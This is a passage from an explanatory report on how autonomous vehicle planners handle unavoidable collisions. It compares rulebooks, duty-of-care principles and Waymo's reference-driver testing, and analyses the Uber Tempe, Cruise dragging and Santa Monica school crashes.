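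The crash-mitigation planner in the University of Waterloo's *System can minimize damage when self-driving vehicles crash* uses a much shorter ranking. Once some collision is inevitable, its first rule is to avoid pedestrians, who have no vehicle around them for protection. It then chooses the least severe crash, based on factors such as relative speed, angle of impact, mass and vehicle type. In its description, the university doesn't say where cyclists rank. The researchers left open whether the AV should put its own passengers first or give everyone equal weight.

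### Any price for a tiny gain

A strict ranking can require a large loss on a lower priority for a tiny gain on a higher one. If the Waterloo planner applied its first rule literally, it would choose a severe head-on crash over a slightly higher chance of brushing a pedestrian at walking speed. In everyday driving, a planner that ranks collision risk above delay would wait behind a cyclist indefinitely to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of hitting them.

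Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, answers this objection with thresholds. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the original rulebooks, lets designers choose a tolerable level of risk for each rule. Only the excess counts:

violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

In the paper's example, an AV travelling at 15 m/s comes within 25 metres of a group of pedestrians on the pavement. One of them might step or fall into the road. Some might take a slowing car as an invitation to cross, so gentle braking makes a collision more likely. The probabilities in the example are illustrative.

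| Trajectory | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Speed at impact | Other rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brake to a stop | 0% | None | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Move 1 metre sideways | 0% | None | Lane keeping |

The rulebook ranks avoiding pedestrians first and lane keeping second, above traffic flow and comfort. If the designer tolerates no collision risk, the AV brakes to a stop, and it would do the same for every similar group on a pavement. If the designer still tolerates no risk but allows a 1-metre deviation from the lane, the AV moves sideways instead. If the designer accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, the AV keeps going, because that trajectory breaks no other rule. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so it isn't enough to predict what the AV would do.

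The choice of risk measure also matters. If the designer considers only the worst possible impact and tolerates one at 13.2 m/s, the AV slows down gently, even though a collision is then ten times as likely as if it kept going.

Thresholds solve the problem of tiny gains, but any risk below the threshold counts as zero. A planner could then choose a 0.09% chance of hitting a pedestrian over no chance at all for the slightest gain on a lower rule. A fleet that accepted the 0.1% risk would hit an average of one pedestrian for every thousand groups it passed. Geisslinger's planner handles this better, because it still includes risk in the score when a trajectory is within the limit. Above the threshold, the original objection still applies, because any further reduction in risk outranks every lower rule.

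The 2026 paper proves that its method never produces circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but it doesn't test the method on a vehicle. Existing rulebook planning algorithms can use the new version directly only if it measures average risk and if violations add up along the trajectory. Worst-case measures are harder to compute.

### Bringing in nobody else

Chris Gerdes at Stanford and colleagues at Ford also use a priority order, but they base it on what road users owe each other. Their paper, *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022), starts from the principle that an AV owes a duty of care to each road user and may not breach its duty to one person to help another. The AV may break a traffic rule only to avoid an imminent collision, when no lawful manoeuvre would work and obeying the rule would do more harm.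 Where the law calls for judgement, for example about whether a double-parked van counts as an obstruction, the AV may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving if the risk is reasonable.

To turn these principles into software, the researchers draw three boundaries around the AV. Inside the outermost one, other road users may force it to brake or steer uncomfortably. The middle boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care, which depends on factors such as speed, the road surface and the type of road user. The innermost boundary marks a collision, with a small margin for sensor error. If the planner predicts that someone or something will cross the innermost boundary, it works through these options in order:

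1. Avoid the collision, obey traffic law and keep the duty-of-care distance from everyone.
2. Give up that distance only from the person or object that the AV is about to hit.
3. Break a traffic rule if necessary, provided that nobody else comes too close and the AV can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state.
4. If the AV can't avoid the collision, brake and steer as hard as possible to make it less severe, still without bringing in anyone else.

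In the earlier example of a cyclist who swerves into the AV's lane, the average risk is slightly higher if the AV brakes than if it swerves towards the oncoming car. Under the duty-of-care principles, the AV should still brake, because swerving would bring it too close to the oncoming driver, who is not part of the conflict. If the other lane were empty, the AV could cross even a double yellow line to avoid the cyclist.

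The planner never calculates the average, so its choice doesn't depend on an exponent or on how many bystanders are on the pavement. This is an advantage over the weighted sum. Aurora's rule against causing a new collision is based on similar reasoning.

### When the duty-based rule does more harm

Average risk differs by only about 5% in the cyclist example, well within the error of any current risk estimate. But the rule would give the same answer if braking were certain to kill the cyclist and swerving carried only a small risk for everyone, or if five cyclists were in the lane and one person was in the oncoming car. D'Amato and colleagues count even a minor collision as harm, so the AV may not scrape the oncoming car's mirror to save a life.

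In his interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes says that people who follow the rules should be able to travel safely, and asks why an automated vehicle should harm someone who isn't part of the conflict. He also argues that nobody can reliably predict how other road users will react or how badly a crash will hurt them. He thinks a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. He and his co-authors accept that their principles don't guarantee the best outcome, but they expect people to trust a car that doesn't compare the worth of people's lives.

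The argument from uncertainty is convincing when the estimated risks are close, but much weaker when one option is almost certainly fatal and the other probably harmless, because even a poor estimate is enough to distinguish them. In those cases, defenders of the rule have to appeal to the oncoming driver's right not to have someone else's danger redirected at them. Some people will accept that right even when respecting it means more deaths, but others will want an exception for extreme differences in risk. Such an exception would require a threshold and bring back the comparison of harms the rule was meant to avoid.

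### When nobody knows who is at fault

Gerdes describes his approach as resolving the conflict with the person who caused it. But the AV may misidentify that person, and Geisslinger's discount for responsibility has the same weakness.

The written principles largely avoid this problem. They define the "imminent hazard" as whoever or whatever is about to come too close, including when a falling object or the AV's own mistake created the danger. The planner therefore doesn't need to establish fault, only to identify whom it is about to hit and who else is nearby. It also makes the same effort to protect a careless cyclist as a careful one, up to the car's physical limits.

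This makes the rule easier to implement but harder to justify as a matter of responsibility. If the AV itself caused the danger, the cyclist is innocent too, yet the AV still isn't allowed to swerve towards the oncoming car. The better justification in such cases is that the AV shouldn't spread the danger to more people. The rulebook that ranks collisions by fault is more vulnerable to error, because misjudging who is to blame can change which vehicle the AV hits.

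### Who sets the distances

The duty-of-care principles also depend on the minimum distance the AV must keep from others. Suppose the AV can swerve around the cyclist and return to its lane in two seconds while an oncoming car is 70 metres away. At 50 km/h each, the two cars cover 56 metres in that time, which leaves 14 metres between them. The AV is allowed to swerve if the minimum distance is 10 metres, but if it is the 79 metres from the RSS calculation, the AV must stay in its lane and could hit the cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues warn about this effect and note that the RSS following distance is considerably longer than the law requires.

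The people who propose these methods mostly don't want manufacturers to make such choices alone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and Censi and colleagues look to regulators, and D'Amato and colleagues want developers to discuss unhelpful traffic rules with regulators instead of choosing which ones to obey. Tolksdorf and colleagues noted in 2026 that, in practice, the responsibility still falls mainly on the vehicle's designer.

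## What deployed vehicles do when a collision cannot be avoided

Researchers have written rules for unavoidable collisions, such as choosing a maneuver on risk alone or braking hard without endangering anyone not already involved. Companies that run automated vehicles publish little about what their vehicles do in the last second before a crash.

### What companies have said

In *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry*, Martinho, Herber and colleagues (2021) studied 86 business and technical documents from 29 companies with permits to test AVs in California. They looked for 21 ethical issues, first by reading and then with text-mining software. They found no dilemmas like the trolley problem. The companies wrote instead about "edge cases", rare and dangerous situations that they test in simulation, and about slowing down where something blocks the sensors' view. None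 of the documents addressed fairness or discrimination.

Nuro, whose small delivery vehicles carry no people, came closest to describing a dilemma. It said that in an unavoidable collision, its vehicle could put the safety of humans, other road users and occupied vehicles ahead of its cargo. The statement doesn't cover the harder case of a vehicle that must hit either a pedestrian or an occupied car.

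Martinho and colleagues concluded that companies "seem invested in a lowest liability risk design strategy". They based this on the companies' calls for clear legal rules, plans for data recorders that would help settle who was at fault, and goal of building a car that never causes a crash. Intel, for example, wrote that a car using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless the pedestrian was running "super-humanly fast".

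These statements show how companies wanted investors, customers and regulators to see them, but not that any planner picks the trajectory with the lowest legal cost in an emergency. The researchers acknowledged that companies curate such documents. Their study also left out blog posts, where Waymo has since described its planner.

Waymo has been more specific about animals. *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024), published in the Wall Street Journal, quoted David Margines, a director of product management at the company. Margines said that for large animals, Waymo prioritises reducing potential injury to humans. For small ones such as chipmunks and birds, he said the software takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous. This seems to mean that a Waymo car will sometimes run over a small animal rather than brake hard.

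Margines's quoted remarks don't cover cats or dogs. Jones reported in December 2025 that Waymo cars had recently been involved in a few incidents that killed pets. Those deaths aren't evidence of how the software weighs a pet's safety against a passenger's, because the car may not have detected the animal or may not have had time to stop.

Waymo's 2025 and 2026 accounts of its planner also do not describe how the car chooses a trajectory when a collision is unavoidable. The validation layer that Waymo describes is a backstop against trajectories that risk a collision, but in an unavoidable collision every trajectory fails that test, so the car needs another rule.

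Digital Trends' *Waymo's cars could soften prior to impact to help protect pedestrians* describes a Waymo patent for a car body that becomes less rigid just before it hits someone. An earlier Google patent, from 2016, was for an adhesive coating that would make a pedestrian stick to the car instead of being thrown onto the road. Both ideas would reduce the harm of a collision without affecting whom the car hits, and neither patent is evidence that Waymo uses the idea.

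### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo has published much more about how it tests emergency responses. It compares its software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a reference model of a driver who is always sober, alert and watching the danger. No human drives like this all the time, so the standard is higher than average human driving.

The model needs a response time, but people react faster to some dangers than to others. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains that real conflicts often have no clear moment at which to "start the clock". Waymo's analysts therefore mark when another road user's behaviour starts to be surprising and when the surprising evidence is complete. The shorter the time between these points, the faster the model responds. Waymo fitted this relationship to recordings of human drivers.

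In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 Waymo paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, the model next tries braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. Its braking builds up quickly to 8.3 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road. Waymo rules out swerves that leave the road or hit a fixed object, then uses the manoeuvre with the best result, whereas a human would have to choose without knowing how each one would end.

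The reference driver's response time strongly affects how hard the test is. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. With the paper's braking figures and a response time of 1 second (an invented figure), the reference driver hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. With a response time of half a second, the impact speed is about 10 km/h. An AV that hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h would do better than a reference driver who responds in 1 second but worse than one who responds in half a second.

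*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) shows how Waymo used the model before it started driverless services in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The test had more than 13,000 simulated scenarios, 48% of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist. In each one, another road user did something surprising and the AV had to respond. Waymo divided the scenarios into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two broad groups, vehicles and vulnerable road users. In every group, the AV had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver, so good results with cars couldn't make up for poor results with pedestrians. Waymo reported that its software passed.

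Waymo also deliberately made the test harder to pass in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists by giving the reference driver a faster response. It explained that it operates in dense cities and that collisions with these road users are more likely to be severe.

Another setting works in the opposite direction. Waymo counts a collision between vehicles as a serious injury event if someone's estimated chance of a MAIS3+ injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians, and 1.5% for child pedestrians because the injury curves don't account for age. A collision that gives a car passenger a 7% chance of serious injury therefore counts as a serious injury event, but one that gives a cyclist the same chance doesn't. Contact with the cyclist still counts as a collision, so the difference matters less than it might. These settings are all part of the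 test, and Waymo doesn't say whether the planner uses anything similar on the road.

### What the test leaves out

Waymo's test provides the least information about collisions that can't be avoided. Waymo doesn't add extra scenarios in which the reference driver model has no chance of avoiding a collision, reasoning that the AV and the model would have the same outcome. That is reasonable for counting collisions, but the two could still crash at different speeds or hit different people.

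The test also leaves out any later collision with someone who wasn't part of the original conflict. If the AV swerves around a pedestrian and a driver in the next lane hits the AV, only the avoided pedestrian collision affects the score. Waymo says including the second collision would require it to estimate how other people would behave. That is difficult, but leaving these collisions out means the test can't show whether the AV protects one person by endangering another.

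In one group of scenarios, a new Waymo software release braked earlier and harder for a crossing pedestrian, where the previous release had braked lightly and passed close by. The new release had more simulated collisions, but Waymo accepted it because it still met the standard and because slowing down seemed more conservative than passing closely.

The reference driver also starts each emergency with the AV's speed and position. If the AV approaches a row of parked vans too fast, the reference driver does too, so the AV can pass the test without having driven carefully beforehand. How a vehicle approaches a hazard also matters in real crashes, including a Waymo car's 2026 collision with a child, which the next section covers.

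Newer models are designed to reproduce more of what human drivers do. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a model's braking and steering with those of people in a driving simulator. The comparison uses only 26 responses for each of two kinds of intersection conflict, because drivers who faced a conflict again had started to expect it. A model like this could become a more realistic benchmark for automated vehicles, but matching a human driver isn't necessarily good enough.

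### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo has also run its software through simulations of real fatal crashes. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An engineering firm reconstructed them from police reports and other records. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software from February 2021, producing 91 simulations of 72 crashes.

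In 52 simulations, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, such as one who ran a red light, and avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else. It prevented 82% of those crashes, made 10% less severe and left 8% unchanged. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

The 10% consists of four crashes in which someone turned left across the car's path. These crashes are the best published evidence of how Waymo's software handles a crash it can't prevent, although the software is now almost six years old. The table gives the speed at which the car hit the other vehicle and the highest estimated risk of serious injury to anyone in the crash.

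| Who turned across the car's path | Impact speed, human driver | Impact speed, Waymo | Injury risk, human driver | Injury risk, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclist | 43 mph | 35 mph | 48% | 37% |
| Car driver | 51 mph | 29 mph | 29% | 12% |
| Car driver | 39 mph | 13 mph | 11% | 0.7% |
| Car driver | 42 mph | 24 mph | 29% | 13% |

In all four cases the software took evasive action and hit the other vehicle at a lower speed than the human driver had. Some of the reduction may come from the software keeping to the speed limit beforehand, which the human drivers may not have done. The smallest proportional improvement was in the crash with the motorcyclist, who was the most vulnerable to injury. One case can't show a pattern, and the most likely explanation is that the software had too little time.

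The 2022 paper added the reference driver to the comparison. Of the 36 responder crashes in which nobody hit the car from behind, Waymo's software had avoided 20 without hard braking or sharp steering. In the remaining 16 emergencies, the software prevented 12 crashes (75%) and the reference driver prevented 10 (62.5%). The software reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the reference driver.

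A newer version of this paper by Scanlon and colleagues, dated April 2026, gives the same figures for the same 16 conflicts in its abstract, so it isn't evidence about Waymo's current software. The difference in prevented crashes is only two cases. Waymo employees ran the simulations, and the other road users in them didn't try to avoid a crash. Real people often brake or swerve, so the results are probably worse for Waymo than they would be in real traffic. The fleet's injury rates are more recent evidence, but they don't isolate unavoidable collisions.

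The injury figures also can't show how the software distributes risk, because the researchers recorded only the highest risk to any one person in each crash. If a manoeuvre reduced a motorcyclist's risk from 48% to 37% but raised the AV passenger's from 1% to 30%, the researchers would record an improvement of 11 percentage points, even though the combined risk had gone up. Waymo's simulator already calculates a risk for each party, so the company could publish both parties' figures.

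### Uber's delayed braking

Crash investigations can reveal rules that companies haven't announced. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent and that braking within its limits couldn't prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking would only make the crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked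 up about a second before the impact.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how, when Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

A rough calculation shows how much harm such rules can cause. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. At that speed, it would have been about 21 metres from her 1.2 seconds before impact. The table assumes braking at 6 m/s² and uses the pedestrian curve from the section on estimating risk.

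| Response with 1.2 seconds left | Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | 16 mph | 1% |
| Wait one second, then brake | 36 mph | 16% |
| Don't brake | 39 mph | 22% |

The figures are only illustrative, since the car was actually slowing slightly for a planned turn. But they show why it is a mistake to treat a collision as equally bad at any speed, because most of the possible benefit came from braking that would still have ended in a crash.

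The concern about false alarms was legitimate, because unnecessary hard braking can injure passengers and cause a crash from behind. A planner can weigh the two dangers by braking when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose braking would prevent 0.2 units of harm if the hazard is real and cause 0.001 units if it isn't (both numbers are invented). To minimize expected harm, the car should brake when the hazard is more than 0.5% likely to be real. If engineers also count passengers' discomfort and lost time, and the harm from braking unnecessarily rises to 0.05, the car should brake only above 20%. The setting for false alarms therefore determines how much risk a pedestrian bears to give passengers a smoother ride.

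Uber's engineers had assumed that an attentive operator would handle emergencies, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that they meant to value passengers' comfort above a pedestrian's life. Uber changed the software after the crash. According to Fortune (2019), it told the NTSB that the new version would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. That would have made the collision avoidable, so we can infer little from it about how the new software would have behaved in a crash that it couldn't prevent.

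### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre

Most discussions of unavoidable collisions leave out what the car does afterwards, which was at issue in the Cruise crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). The law firm Quinn Emanuel described this sequence in a report that Cruise commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

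The engineering firm Exponent investigated the technical cause and found that the robotaxi had correctly detected and tracked the pedestrian before she was thrown into its path (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). But the software then classified the impact as a side collision, which led the car to pull over.

After the impact, most of the woman's body was outside the lidar's view, according to Carrier Management (2024). A side camera could still see her feet and lower legs. Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) adds that the software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

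Pulling over after a minor side collision between cars is sensible because it clears the lane and moves passengers away from other traffic. Staying still is safer for anyone trapped under or beside the car. Cruise's software selected between the two according to how it classified the impact, so a single misclassification was enough to put all the risk on the pedestrian.

The inequality for false alarms applies here too. A car stopped in a traffic lane creates a small risk for many people, while moving off could kill someone the sensors can't see. Even a low probability that a person is under the car could justify waiting until someone has checked. The robotaxi was tracking a pedestrian just before an impact and then lost track of her, which is strong evidence that she might be under the car.

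In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software for a defect. According to NHTSA's record, a subsystem could make the car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. The investigations don't show that anyone at the company had compared the danger to a trapped pedestrian with the benefits of clearing the road.

These reports have limits as evidence. Quinn Emanuel's clients included Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions (Smith, 2024). Koopman (2024), who used the commissioned reports to analyse the crash, notes that the public version of Exponent's report has redactions. These gaps matter more for judging the company's conduct than for establishing how the car moved, since Cruise's recall is consistent with Exponent's explanation.

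### How training sets the response

Uber's rule against braking only to reduce severity was part of the design, so investigators could find it. A learned planner could behave the same way without anyone writing such a rule. The example below uses invented penalties to show how this could happen in reinforcement learning when the car can't avoid a collision. The penalty is 100 for every collision in one version and 100 multiplied by the harm in the other.

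| Response | Harm | Penalty for discomfort | Total, same penalty for every collision | Total, penalty depends on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.02 | 2 | 102 | **4** |
| Brake gently | 0.30 | 0.5 | **100.5** | 30.5 |

When a collision is unavoidable, a planner trained with the same penalty for every collision learns to brake gently, because hard braking only adds discomfort, while one trained with a penalty that depends on harm learns to brake hard. Both would learn to avoid a collision when they can, so a developer who tested only avoidable collisions might never notice the difference.

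Waymo also shapes how its cars respond to an unavoidable collision by correcting past driving. When its Critic flags poor driving by cars on the road, the company generates better alternatives, uses them as training examples and tests the result in simulation. The Critic evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth progress and comfort. These aims conflict in an emergency, and the examples Waymo treats as improvements partly determine which aim the car gives up first.

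A network trained to stay close to typical human trajectories may learn very little about how to respond when a collision is unavoidable. Recordings of human driving contain few such collisions, and the drivers in them often react late or not at all. In the Waymo presentation *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke also warns that models trained to copy experts may be optimising an "incomplete or mis-specified objective".

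Engineers can still inspect parts of such a system. Waymo's model produces explicit lists of objects and road features as well as trajectories, so after a crash, staff could check whether the software had detected a pedestrian and whether the validation layer had rejected a trajectory. A network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands may provide no such record. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety standard at its scale. The article names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking that approach. Waymo has a commercial interest in the argument and hasn't published the comparison behind it.

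To understand why a car chose one crash over another, a regulator needs to know more than what the car detected. It could ask the company to simulate the same unavoidable collision many times, changing one detail each time, such as whether the person in front is on a bicycle or in a car, or whether the next lane is empty. The results would show when the car brakes, when it swerves and how each person's risk changes. This method works whether the planner's trade-offs are in a written formula or in the weights of a neural network.

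## How speed and road position shift risk before an emergency

Whether a collision is unavoidable depends partly on what the car was doing beforehand. Suppose that a child steps out 4.5 metres ahead of an AV, which takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The speed at which it hits the child is:

v_impact = √(v² − 2b(d − vρ))

Here v is the car's speed when the child appears, d is the distance to the child, ρ is the reaction time and b is the braking rate. If the number under the root is negative, the car stops in time. The risk of death in the table comes from the pedestrian curve used earlier, which isn't specific to children.

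| Speed when the child appears | Distance before braking starts | Speed at impact | Child's risk of death | Time to drive 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2 m/s (25 mph) | 2.2 m | 9.4 m/s | 2.1% | 9 s |
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 1.5 m | 3.2 m/s | 0.3% | 13 s |
| 4.5 m/s (10 mph) | 0.9 m | Stops in time | 0% | 22 s |

Approaching at 7.6 m/s instead of 11.2, about a third slower, cuts the impact speed by two thirds. Each metre of braking removes the same amount of energy at any speed, and the slower car also has more distance left to brake. A car approaching at up to about 7 m/s (16 mph) stops before it reaches the child.

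Slowing down protects the child but delays other people. Suppose the AV has one passenger, and two cars with one person each are following it along a 100-metre stretch. Slowing from 11.2 to 7.6 m/s delays each of the three people by about 4 seconds. If a child steps out like this once in a million passes, these delays add up to about 22 years for each death prevented. Slowing further to 4.5 m/s adds about 300 years of delay for each additional death prevented. But if a child steps out once in 10,000 passes, which is more plausible outside a school in the morning, the figures fall to about 80 days and three years.

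Counting serious injuries as well as deaths would strengthen the case for slowing down. The weight on delay in a planner's cost function sets a trade-off between time and harm, even if no engineer has calculated it. A planner that uses the same probability of a hidden child everywhere will drive too slowly on most streets or too fast near schools.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at the middle speed in the table hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At about 8:30 a.m., the car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned onto 24th Street with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away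 from the Waymo car, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it.

The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit the girl near its right front headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and a remote Waymo worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The girl had come from the car's left, so she had already crossed most of its width. If the car had been going a little slower when she appeared, she might have been clear before it arrived.

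Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the modelled driver would have started braking only about a quarter of a second after the car did.

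The crash happened in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph one. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argued that the car had probably been above the lower limit moments earlier, but the published figures don't establish that. If the girl appeared about 5 metres before the point of impact, the car could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph in the roughly 7 metres after the boundary.

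Five days after the crash, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26001, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is examining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. The agency also wanted to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact. Police said the girl had crossed away from a crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

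NHTSA then sent Waymo 12 requests. It asked how the company maps school zones, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and which related design changes it had made or planned. It also asked for the car's planned paths, its predictions of other people's movements, and video from the 30 seconds before contact, which is long enough to cover the approach as well as the braking. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the requests but leaves out the answers. Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026).

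Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA was checking, in a separate inquiry, whether a software update had stopped Waymo cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. A stopped school bus is one of the clearest warnings that children may be hidden from view, so these incidents also bear on how well the cars respond to context.

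### Where the comparison starts

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman objects that Waymo's comparison leaves out the caution a driver should have shown before the child became visible, because it gives the modelled human the same speed as the car. He wants the car compared with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks of the situation. He argues that a child coming out from between stopped cars at drop-off time is an ordinary event that a driver should expect.

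Koopman applies the same argument to a Zoox robotaxi that hit an opening car door six days earlier. Zoox called the contact unavoidable. He asks whether a careful driver who had seen someone park would have slowed down or moved left within the lane. He acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether either car had already adapted its driving.

In the stopping example, a driver who takes 0.44 seconds to react hits the child at 14 mph from a starting speed of 17 mph, which matches the result Waymo gave for its model. From 12 mph, the same driver stops in time. A human who reacts more slowly than the computer therefore avoids a collision that the computer doesn't, by approaching 5 mph slower. The real distances may have been different, since neither Waymo's account nor the NTSB's preliminary findings include how far away the girl was when she appeared.

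Waymo can reply that its researchers never meant the model to judge the approach. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* states that the modelled human "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test, to isolate the response to a conflict. The car was also travelling 8 mph below the limit, unlike the robot Koopman describes, which drives obliviously at the posted speed. A car that reacts faster can also safely approach somewhat faster. In the example, the AV can stop in time from about 16 mph, the driver who takes 0.44 seconds to react from about 13 mph, and a driver who takes one second from about 8 mph.

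This is a good defence of the model, but not of how Waymo used it in January, when the company presented the lower impact speed as evidence of the car's "material safety benefit". The comparison supports a claim about reactions, but it can't show that 17 mph was a careful speed. Waymo didn't say in its account whether the software had slowed down because of the school or was still accelerating after the turn. Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025) says its driver respects speed limits, but a legal speed can still be too fast beside a queue of cars with children getting out. The car was also empty, so going slower would have delayed only the traffic behind and perhaps the next customer.

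In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer reference driver model that can also reproduce how a human drives leading up to a crash. A simulation starting at the turn onto 24th Street would address Koopman's argument much more directly than the 14 mph figure does, though the result would still depend on how cautious a driver Waymo chose to model.

### Planning for people the car can't see

A planner can allow for a hidden child by limiting its speed to one from which it could stop in the space it can see:

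v_max = √(b²ρ² + 2bd) − bρ

Here d is the distance to the nearest point where someone could step out. With the same braking and reaction time as before, the limit is 9.1 m/s when that point is 7 metres away and 4.3 m/s when it is 2 metres away. On a street lined with parked cars, someone could always step out a metre ahead, so the AV would have to drive at 2.7 m/s, a jogging pace. Few passengers or other drivers would tolerate that speed on every such street.

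Alternatively, the planner can place an imagined pedestrian at the edge of each area its sensors can't see, assign a probability that the pedestrian is there and will step out, and calculate collision risk as it would for a visible pedestrian. When the car gets far enough past a van to see that nobody is behind it, the planner removes the imagined pedestrian and the car can speed up again.

The probability that someone will appear should depend on context. It should be higher when there is a crossing guard, a queue outside a school, a car that has just parked or a ball rolling into the road. Engineers can write these cues into the planner or train a network to recognise them. Either way, they need evidence about how often people step out, which crash records alone don't provide.

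Dashcams record more of ordinary traffic. Waymo's *Protecting Vulnerable Road Users* describes a study with the dashcam company Nexar that reconstructed 335 collisions between human-driven vehicles and pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, drawn from more than 500 million miles of driving. Limited visibility and surprising behaviour by the vulnerable road user correlated with differences in collision speed and estimated injury risk. The footage without collisions in such a data set could help researchers estimate the missing probabilities if they also counted the people who stepped out and weren't hit.

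Moving away from the row of vehicles also helps. If a child runs out at 3 m/s, each extra metre of clearance gives the planner another third of a second to respond before the child reaches the car's path. At 7.6 m/s, the car covers 2.5 metres in that time, more than half the distance in the stopping example. The sensors can also see further round the vehicles. But moving over usually brings the car closer to someone on the other side of the lane.

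### Between a cyclist and a truck

The first person killed by a car in the United States died in a situation like this, as *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) recounts. In New York in 1899, Henry Bliss stepped down from a streetcar and turned to help his companion. A truck was parked on the right of the lane, so an approaching car passed unusually close to the streetcar and hit him. By keeping clear of the truck, the driver had increased the risk to anyone stepping off the streetcar.

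Suppose an AV drives between a cyclist on its right and a truck on its left, with 2 metres of free space to divide between them. The standard deviation of the forecast sideways position is 0.4 metres for the cyclist and 0.2 metres for the truck. A collision with the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.3, and a scrape with the truck would cause the AV's passenger a harm of 0.02. All these figures are invented. The truck's driver is in almost no danger because of the truck's mass.

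| Gap to cyclist | Gap to truck | Cyclist's risk, per 100,000 | Passenger's risk, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 186 | Almost 0 |
| 1.4 m | 0.6 m | 7 | 3 |
| 1.6 m | 0.4 m | 1 | 46 |

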